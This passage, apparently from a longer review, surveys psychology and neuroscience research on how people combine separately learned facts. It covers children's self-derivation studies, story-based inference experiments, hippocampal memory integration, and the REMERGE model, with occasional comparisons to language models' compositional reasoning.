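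Varga and Bauer asked 78 of the students whether they had noticed that some facts were related. The 62% who had noticed tended to do better (a correlation of 0.44). Noticing may have helped them, but the survey came after the test, so some students may have noticed only because they had managed to combine facts.

In two other experiments, a hint just before the test raised scores, but a hint between the two lessons did not. Bauer reports that 8-year-olds still seem to need explicit prompts to recall the earlier fact, while adults often recall it unprompted.

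People also remember much of what they work out. A week later, the students in the main experiment correctly answered 42% of the same open questions, down from 50%, and most had lost no more than two answers. Some may have worked the answers out again instead of remembering them. *Integrating across episodes* (2016) tested 4-year-olds over a week, and Bauer describes little or no forgetting at either age. Children and adults can also combine a fact they have worked out with one they were taught, which resembles a three-hop chain done in two stages.

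### Failing with both facts in memory

Many wrong answers in these experiments are due to forgetting. Bauer and San Souci also asked the children about each fact separately, so we can calculate a compositionality gap like the one for models. In a second experiment with fifteen more 4-year-olds, they repeated each fact and asked about it until the child got it right, up to four times.

| | Children who recalled both facts | Of these, answered the open question | Gap |
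|---|---|---|---|
| Age 4, stories only | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Age 4, extra practice | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Age 6 | 10 | 9 | 10% |

With so few children, these percentages are very rough. For 8-year-olds, Bauer reports that children remembered both facts 88% of the time. If the score of 75% on open questions comes from the same children, they failed at least 15% of the time when they had both facts, since

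(88 − 75) / 88 ≈ 0.15

Children, like models, can know two facts and still fail to combine them. The largest Llama 3 model failed to combine facts it knew 39% of the time on a mixture of tasks. When Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned models on two new facts in separate documents, the models failed close to 100% of the time.

Of the 17 children who correctly answered the open question, four recalled only one of the two facts. They may have guessed, or they may have combined the facts earlier and then forgotten one.

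The extra practice raised the 4-year-olds' score on the open question from 13% to 33%, but some children still forgot facts during the session. Eleven of the fifteen could recall both facts right after the stories, and only six could at the end of the session.

Part of the remaining difficulty is selecting the right facts. When 4-year-olds had learned four facts about dolphins, including facts about their fins and sleep, none answered the open question correctly and their multiple-choice score was at chance. With only the two necessary facts, 4-year-olds scored 13% on the open question and 50% on multiple choice. By age 8, children did well even with the extra facts. Small language models have similar trouble when the prompt includes facts they don't need.

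Varga and Bauer's procedure didn't include a test of the single facts, so their 50% can't be divided into forgetting and failure to combine.

### A virtual museum

Cronin-Golomb and Bauer (2022), in *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions*, also tested adults on single facts, using three online exhibits that an art history museum made for the public. The exhibits were about Native American footwear, color in the classical world and snakes in ancient Egypt. Each had around a thousand words of text, and students typically spent three to five minutes on it without knowing they would be tested.

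Some questions required one fact from an exhibit. Others required two. For example, one question asked who brought the heart-berry, and students had to combine the fact that the strawberry is also called the heart-berry with the fact that, in Iroquois belief, Sky Woman brought the strawberry to earth. A third kind required one fact from an exhibit and one that students already knew. For example, an exhibit showed that azurite is blue, and the question asked what color yellow paint turns when mixed with azurite.

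The three groups of 30 people in Cronin-Golomb and Bauer's study did different things after each exhibit. The table gives their scores on open questions.

| After each exhibit | One exhibit fact | Two exhibit facts | One exhibit fact and prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied out an unrelated poem | 49% | 28% | 31% |
| Wrote down what they remembered | 53% | 32% | 35% |
| Copied what someone else had remembered | 52% | 33% | 42% |

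Forgetting could explain the whole difference between the first two columns. If everyone in the first group remembered each fact with a probability of 0.49, they would remember both facts of a pair 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.49). But some people remembered far more than others, which makes it more common to remember both. With the standard deviation of 0.23 in that group, the expected figure is

0.49² + 0.23² ≈ 0.29

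The actual score was 28%. The same calculation gives 33% and 31% for the other two groups, which scored 32% and 33%. These students may therefore have combined the facts nearly every time they remembered both. This is only an estimate, because the one-fact questions may not have covered the facts needed for the two-fact questions.

Forgetting explains the last column less well. The first group scored 49% on questions about one exhibit fact but 31% on these, even though most students surely know that blue and yellow make green. Students may not have realized which piece of knowledge they needed, or the questions may just have been harder. In another experiment, 25 adults got 52% right when they had to combine new facts with what they already knew.

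The three groups' scores did not differ reliably, so neither kind of review clearly helped. People who wrote down more from memory did better on the test, but people who copied more of the same material did not. Cronin-Golomb and Bauer see this as a sign that recalling and copying work differently, but the people who wrote down more from memory presumably had better memories to begin with.

### Facts read together and facts read apart

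*Human Processing of Knowledge from Texts* (Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth, 1979) describes the closest human counterpart to training a model on two facts in the same document or in separate ones. In its experiments, some of which were first published in 1977, students read stories about invented countries. In one country, the Domestic Welfare Agency distributes information about professional options, and information about professional options is distributed by computer terminals. The students had to use these two facts to match the agency with the terminals.

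The two facts came one after the other in the same story for some of the 64 students, and in different stories for others. The part the facts shared was worded either the same way in both or differently, for example with "provides career counseling" in one of them. The table shows how often students made the right match. Guessing among the 18 listed items would be right about 6% of the time.

| | Same wording | Different wording |
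|---|---|---|
| Same story | 45% | 40% |
| Different stories | 35% | 19% |

Separating the facts made them harder to combine, but students still did much better than chance. When Balesni and colleagues put facts in separate documents, Llama's immediate answers fell to chance.

Different wording mattered mainly when the facts were in different stories. Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth propose that people combine two facts if reading the second reminds them of the first. The first is easy to remember when it was in the previous sentence. Otherwise, it helps if the second repeats some of the first one's words.

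Another test gave students the part that two facts shared and asked for both items that went with it. When the facts had different wordings and came from different stories, students picked the item they had read with the wording used in the test 59% of the time and the other item 45% of the time. They got both right 25% of the time, close to the 27% expected if the two memories were independent (0.59 × 0.45). Remembering one fact therefore seems to have helped students little in finding the other.

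In a later experiment, students learned from one story that Albert Profiro hated all dictators and from another that King Egbert was a dictator, then had to judge whether Albert hated Egbert. After correction for guessing, they got 78% of such conclusions right, whether the test came immediately or after 30 minutes. When the stories used different words, such as "dictator" and "autocrat", they got 57% right immediately and 65% after the delay. These scores include only conclusions that a student judged correctly when the two facts were printed just above them, so the errors came from failing to bring the facts together, not from faulty logic.

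Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth also added footnotes to the second fact. On a later reasoning test, readers did best if the footnote had repeated the related fact from the earlier text, and less well if it had also stated the conclusion. Lampinen and colleagues' models, by contrast, benefited from training on conclusions that another run of the model had drawn.

### Reasoning from memory or with the text open

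In a small experiment with eight people, Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth compared reasoning from memory with reasoning while looking at the text. People did better from memory, which seems to be the opposite of what happens in models. They accepted 82% of the true conclusions from memory, but only 62% when they could look at the text. They could give a correct justification 75% of the time from memory, compared with 48% with the text.

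The comparison was uneven, however, because people prepared more thoroughly for the memory test. They studied the stories, took a quiz on them and corrected their mistakes. When they were going to have the text during the test, they only skimmed it first. Nobody both studied the stories carefully and had the text during the test, so the results don't show whether having the text helps or hurts.

People were recorded thinking aloud as they judged conclusions with the text in front of them. In 30% of their judgments of true conclusions, they searched the text for the conclusion itself, rather than for two facts that together implied it, and decided it was false when they didn't find it.

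When the two facts were printed directly above the conclusion, the same people were right more than 98% of the time. This is more like giving a model both facts in a short prompt. Like models, people can combine two facts very easily when they don't have to search for them.

### Time to think

None of these experiments prevented people from reasoning step by step before they answered. Varga and Bauer gave students unlimited time, and the students took 4.5 seconds on average when they were right and 13.5 seconds when they were wrong. That is long enough to think "Duchamp made *Fountain*" and then ask what *Fountain* was made from. Students who had noticed that the facts were related spent longer on the questions they got wrong, which suggests that they were deliberately searching for the answer.

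The people in Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth's small experiment took even longer, averaging 28.8 seconds to accept a true conclusion from memory and justify it. They usually mentioned only the two facts they needed, which Thorndyke and Hayes-Roth take as evidence that both facts came to mind automatically. But people who say both facts aloud before answering are doing what a model does when it writes out its steps, so human scores are more comparable to the scores of models that use a chain of thought than to those of models that answer immediately.

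People may also combine the facts before anyone asks the question. According to *Constructing a Knowledge Base through Memory Integration*, brain recordings show that people recognize within 400 milliseconds of encountering the second fact that it can be combined with the first. If they work out the conclusion then, they only have to recall that one fact at the test.

Experimenters could make a closer comparison with latent composition by first teaching people the single facts until they knew them perfectly, as fine-tuning does for models. People would then have to answer within a second or two while repeating an irrelevant word aloud, which would make silent reasoning harder. They might still combine facts while learning them, but experimenters could reduce this by teaching so many facts that people were unlikely to notice which ones were related.

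## When memory joins separately learned facts: at learning or at the question

A student who reads separately that Duchamp's best-known work is *Fountain* and that *Fountain* was made from a urinal may combine the two facts on reading the second, or only when someone asks what Duchamp's best-known work was made from. The answer is the same either way, so to tell the two cases apart, psychologists have looked at brain activity, answer times and what else people remember.

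Zeithamova, Schlichting and Preston (2012), in *The hippocampus and inferential reasoning*, give an everyday example. You see a man leave the house next door with a Great Dane, and a few days later you see a woman walking the same dog in the park. You may conclude that the man and woman are a couple, although you have never seen them together. In the laboratory version, the associative inference task, people learn that A goes with B (a zucchini with a pail), then that B goes with C (the pail with a truck). They then choose which of two items goes with A. The pairs are arbitrary, so nobody knows the answer beforehand.

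There are two accounts of how people do this. In the first, seeing the pail with the truck reminds them of the zucchini, and they store all three in one memory, so they can answer the later question with a single recall. In the second, the two pairs stay separate in memory until the question comes, and people then use the zucchini to recall the pail and the pail to recall the truck.

Both accounts involve the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering events. Rats with a damaged hippocampus learned pairs of odors about as quickly as healthy rats but did much worse at inferring the relation between A and C. The damage came before the training, so it could have interfered during learning or at the question. In a later experiment on a similar task, the damage came after the training and animals still failed. This result doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because the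 damage could have erased a joint memory or prevented chaining.

### Evidence for joining at learning

*Integrating Memories in the Human Brain* (Shohamy and Wagner, 2008) used a related task with faces and scenes. Suppose two faces are paired with the same beach, and the first face is also paired with a forest. People who treat the faces as equivalent will pick the forest for the second face too. After eight rounds of practice, people got about 90% of the practiced combinations right, but their scores on the new ones ranged from 38% to over 90%.

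Brain scans showed that activity in the hippocampus rose between early and late practice in the half of participants who later did best on new combinations, but not in the other half. Activity in part of the midbrain changed along with it. During the test, Alzforum reports, hippocampal activity had no relation to how well people did. This fits the first account, in which memory joins the facts during learning.

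But more activity during learning could mean that people were memorizing each pair more firmly. In *Hippocampal and Ventral Medial Prefrontal Activation during Retrieval-Mediated Learning Supports Novel Inference*, Zeithamova, Dominick and Preston (2012) therefore looked for signs of the missing item itself. They showed people pairs of photographs of objects and outdoor scenes, alternating between overlapping pairs (A with B, B with C, then A with B again) until each pair had appeared three times. They trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a person was processing an object or a scene.

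The important comparison was among A–B pairs of two objects, where the absent C was either a third object or a scene. The type of C made no difference the first time people saw an A–B pair, because they had not yet seen C. The second and third times, the classifier detected more scene-like activity when C was a scene, although only objects were on the screen. People were thinking of the absent C, or at least of its category.

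The 26 people in the analysis got 91.8% of the learned pairs and 82.3% of the A–C questions right, with two options each. Those who showed more reactivation did better on A–C questions (a correlation of 0.46). Those whose hippocampal activity fell more over the repetitions also did better (0.51), which Zeithamova and colleagues suggest could mean that they had already joined the pairs. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, people whose activity rose more did better (0.38).

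Memory for the pairs correlated much more strongly with performance on A–C questions, at 0.76. When Zeithamova and colleagues took memory for the pairs into account, the prefrontal correlation rose to 0.53. The hippocampal correlation fell to 0.22 and was no longer reliable, although it remained reliable in the right hippocampus (0.39). The correlation of 0.46 for reactivation does not take memory for the pairs into account.

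A later study, *Memory reactivation and suppression modulate integration of the semantic features of related* (2023), measured the content of the memories more directly. It used a model of word meaning based on Wikipedia to predict what brain activity would look like if a memory combined the meanings of two overlapping events. The front part of the hippocampus showed such combined patterns, which are better evidence of a joint memory than a change in the amount of activity.

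### Fast and slow learning

The idea of a joint memory conflicts with complementary learning systems, an influential theory of what the hippocampus is for (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995). Lampinen and colleagues drew on the same theory in their argument for episodic memory. It describes a fast and a slow learning system. The fast system, the hippocampus, keeps episodes distinct, so a driver can remember where the car is today without confusing it with where it was yesterday. The slow system, the neocortex (the brain's outer layer), gives related things similar representations. It has to learn slowly because fast changes to shared representations would overwrite existing knowledge. The hippocampus can help by replaying episodes, for example during sleep, so that the neocortex processes them many times among other experiences. In a 2016 update, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland argue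 that any intelligent agent needs both systems.

People can infer that A goes with C after a single session, which is too short for the slow system. In *Generalization Through the Recurrent Interaction of Episodic Memories*, Kumaran and McClelland (2012) propose how the hippocampus could help with this inference without ever merging the separate memories.

### REMERGE

Their model, REMERGE, has one layer of units for single items and another for remembered pairs. Activity runs in both directions between the layers, so the output of one round becomes the input to the next. Suppose the model has stored the pairs A–B, B–C, X–Y and Y–Z, and has to choose whether C or Z goes with A:

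1. The question activates A, C and Z. Each of the pairs A–B, B–C and Y–Z contains one of these items, so all three pairs become equally active.
2. The pairs pass activity back to their items. B receives it from both A–B and B–C, while Y receives it only from Y–Z. B therefore becomes more active than Y, although neither is in the question.
3. B passes activity back to A–B and B–C, which now become more active than Y–Z.
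4. B–C activates C as an answer more strongly than Y–Z activates Z, and the model chooses C.

The model stores no link between A and C. It links them through B each time the question comes up, without changing its connections.

Pairs compete for activity. If pair i receives input n<sub>i</sub>, its activity is

y<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>n<sub>i</sub>/τ</sup> / (K + Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>n<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup>)

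where K is a constant that keeps all the pairs quiet when the input resembles nothing in memory. The "temperature" τ sets how fierce the competition is. With τ = 0.2, a pair that receives 0.2 more input than another is e<sup>1</sup>, or about 2.7, times as active. With τ = 0.4 it is only about 1.6 times as active. A very low temperature lets one pair take nearly all the activity, which is good for recalling a single episode but bad for chaining, because A–B and B–C have to be active together.

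Kumaran and McClelland use the model to reinterpret brain scans from a 2010 experiment by Zeithamova and Preston. People saw each pair once, and their hippocampus was more active during B–C pairs when they later got the A–C question right. The experimenters took this as a sign that people were joining the pairs. But a person with a strong memory of A–B will be reminded of it on seeing B–C, and will also find it easier to chain the two pairs later. People who were reminded of A–B would then do better on the A–C question even if nobody stored a joint memory.

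This objection also applies to the 2012 experiment, and controlling for accuracy on the pairs may not remove it. In REMERGE, chaining often needs stronger memories than recognizing a pair does, so two people who both recognize almost every pair can still differ in how well they chain.

The simulations show only that chaining could have produced the results. Kumaran and McClelland chose the temperature and the strengths of the memories to match each experiment, but they still could not match every result. In their simulation of Shohamy and Wagner's experiment, activity rose during practice in both good and poor performers, while in people it rose only in the good performers.

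### Slower answers and memory for the pairs

If people chain the pairs when the question comes, A–C questions should take longer than questions about pairs they have seen. Banino, Koster and colleagues (2016), in *Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization*, measured these times. They also asked people, after each choice of an item's partner, whether the two had appeared together or were only linked through a third item. Guessing would be right half the time on both questions.

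| | A–B | B–C | A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, right partner | 93% | 89% | 83% |
| Experiment 1, time to choose | 2.8 s | 3.6 s | 4.7 s |
| Experiment 1, knew whether they had appeared together | 83% | 57% | 69% |
| Experiment 2, right partner | 89% | 80% | 66% |
| Experiment 2, time to choose | 1.9 s | 2.2 s | 2.6 s |
| Experiment 2, knew whether they had appeared together | 72% | 50% | 54% |

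A–C answers were the slowest in both experiments and in a third. Chaining predicts this, but a joint memory could also produce slow A–C answers. People saw A and B together on the screen but would have had to imagine A with C, and the imagined link may be weaker.

The second question gives a better test, because the two accounts make opposite predictions about it. If people blend A, B and C into one memory, they should lose track of which items appeared together, so those who do better on A–C questions should remember the pairs worse. If people chain separate memories, those who do better should remember the pairs better. In all three experiments, people who remembered the pairs as separate events did better on A–C questions.

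The near-chance scores for B–C pairs look more like blending, since people knew that B and C were connected but could barely tell whether they had seen them together. But Banino and colleagues simulated both accounts and found that chaining fit the whole pattern better. Differences in attention could also have produced the positive relation, because someone who studies the pictures carefully will do better on everything.

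In Experiment 1, people knew that A–C questions were coming, which gave them a reason to join the pairs early. In Experiment 2, people didn't know this, and the instructions told them to keep the pairs separate. They still chose the right partner 66% of the time, so people can draw the inference without preparing for it.

### Telling the accounts apart

Kumaran and McClelland propose an experiment in which people first learn a ranking of six items from neighboring pairs: A beats B, B beats C, and so on down to F. They then learn that F beats A, which turns the ranking into a circle. B is now three steps ahead of E in one direction and three steps behind it in the other, so someone who links the pairs only when asked to compare B and E should choose each equally often. Someone who stored an overall order during the first learning should still prefer B, because the new pair doesn't change that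 memory. Studies of chimpanzees and rats suggest that an inconsistent pair does disrupt such choices, but they are too small to settle the question.

Other experiments suggest that both accounts are right under different conditions. In *Learning-related representational changes reveal dissociable integration and separation signatures in the hippocampus* (2015), people's brain activity showed joint memories when they had learned all the A–B pairs thoroughly before seeing any B–C pairs. When the pairs were mixed, the memories became more distinct, probably because a weak memory of A–B doesn't come to mind when people first see B–C. *Episodic events are flexibly encoded in both integrated and separated neural representations* (2026) concludes that the brain can keep both kinds of memory of the same event. One proposal is that the front of the hippocampus holds the joint version and the back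 holds the separate one.

REMERGE is compatible with this. Kumaran and McClelland accept that people may store a conclusion after reaching it by chaining, and that it could then exist alongside the separate memories of the pairs.

People may also join memories between learning and the question. In one experiment that Kumaran and McClelland discuss, people who had learned a ranking from neighboring pairs were at chance on new comparisons 20 minutes later, but another group got 75% right after 12 hours without further practice. REMERGE can reproduce this difference if the memories of the pairs grow slightly stronger over those hours. It can't explain why sleep helped most with items far apart in the ranking. That result is easier to explain if people had built up the whole order. *Integration of overlapping sequences emerges with consolidation through medial prefrontal cortex neural* (Tompary,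 Davachi and Audrain, 2024) reports a similar delay. Seeing one object sped up people's responses to another that they had never seen with it, but only if they had learned the overlapping sequences a day earlier.

### Recalling earlier material while studying

If joining facts during learning helps, students should benefit from recalling what they already know when they study something new. Van Kesteren, Krabbendam and Meeter (2018), in *Integrating educational knowledge*, tested this with material from psychology and family studies courses. Students learned an unfamiliar word with a picture, then the same word with a short description, and had to recall the picture while they read the description. They rated how strongly they had recalled it. Later they saw only the description and had to say which picture went with it.

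The analysis covered 21 students in one experiment and 23 in another. Students recalled the picture more often when it fitted the description (60% and 62% of the time) than when it did not (42% and 41%). In both experiments, they also did better on items when they had rated their memory of the picture as stronger, whether or not the picture fitted.

van Kesteren and colleagues conclude that reactivating earlier knowledge improves learning, but they measured reactivation and did not control it. Some pictures may have been easier to remember both during study and at the test. (Students recalled about 97% of the pictures before they saw the descriptions, so few had been forgotten outright.) The first experiment did include an attempt to change reactivation. For some items, the word appeared alone for 1.5 seconds before the description, to give students time to think of the picture. This made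 no significant difference.

### Stimulating the brain before learning

Researchers can also test for causation, not just correlation, by changing brain activity directly. In *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, Zhang, Lochner and colleagues (2026) passed a weak electric current through the scalp, expecting it to make the brain area below more excitable. They targeted two areas on the left side. The angular gyrus, toward the back, seems to help bind different kinds of information together, and the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, toward the front, helps select relevant meanings and suppress irrelevant ones.

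Adults aged 18 to 35 received either 20 minutes of current or a sham treatment that stopped after about a minute, and could not tell which they had received. They then took a self-derivation test like Bauer's, with 30 pairs of facts.

| | Angular gyrus, current | Angular gyrus, sham | Prefrontal cortex, current | Prefrontal cortex, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 25 | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Average score out of 30 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
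| Variance of scores | 32 | 69 | 58 | 40 |
| Correlation of score with IQ | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Neither kind of stimulation reliably raised the average score or made people respond faster while they read the facts. But with about 26 people in each group, the experiments were likely to detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points, so the stimulation could have had a smaller benefit.

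Two other differences were statistically significant. Scores varied less after stimulation of the angular gyrus, with fewer very low scores, and stimulation of the prefrontal cortex weakened the relation between score and IQ. Zhang and colleagues had predicted the second result before they collected the data, which makes it more credible than the first. Both results only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047 and p = 0.034), and the groups were small and several comparisons were made.

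Even a clear benefit would not have shown when people combine the facts. They received the current before learning, and its effects can continue after it stops, so it could have influenced how they read the facts, how they answered the questions, or both. An experiment could separate these effects by having everyone learn the facts first, then stimulating half the people before the test.
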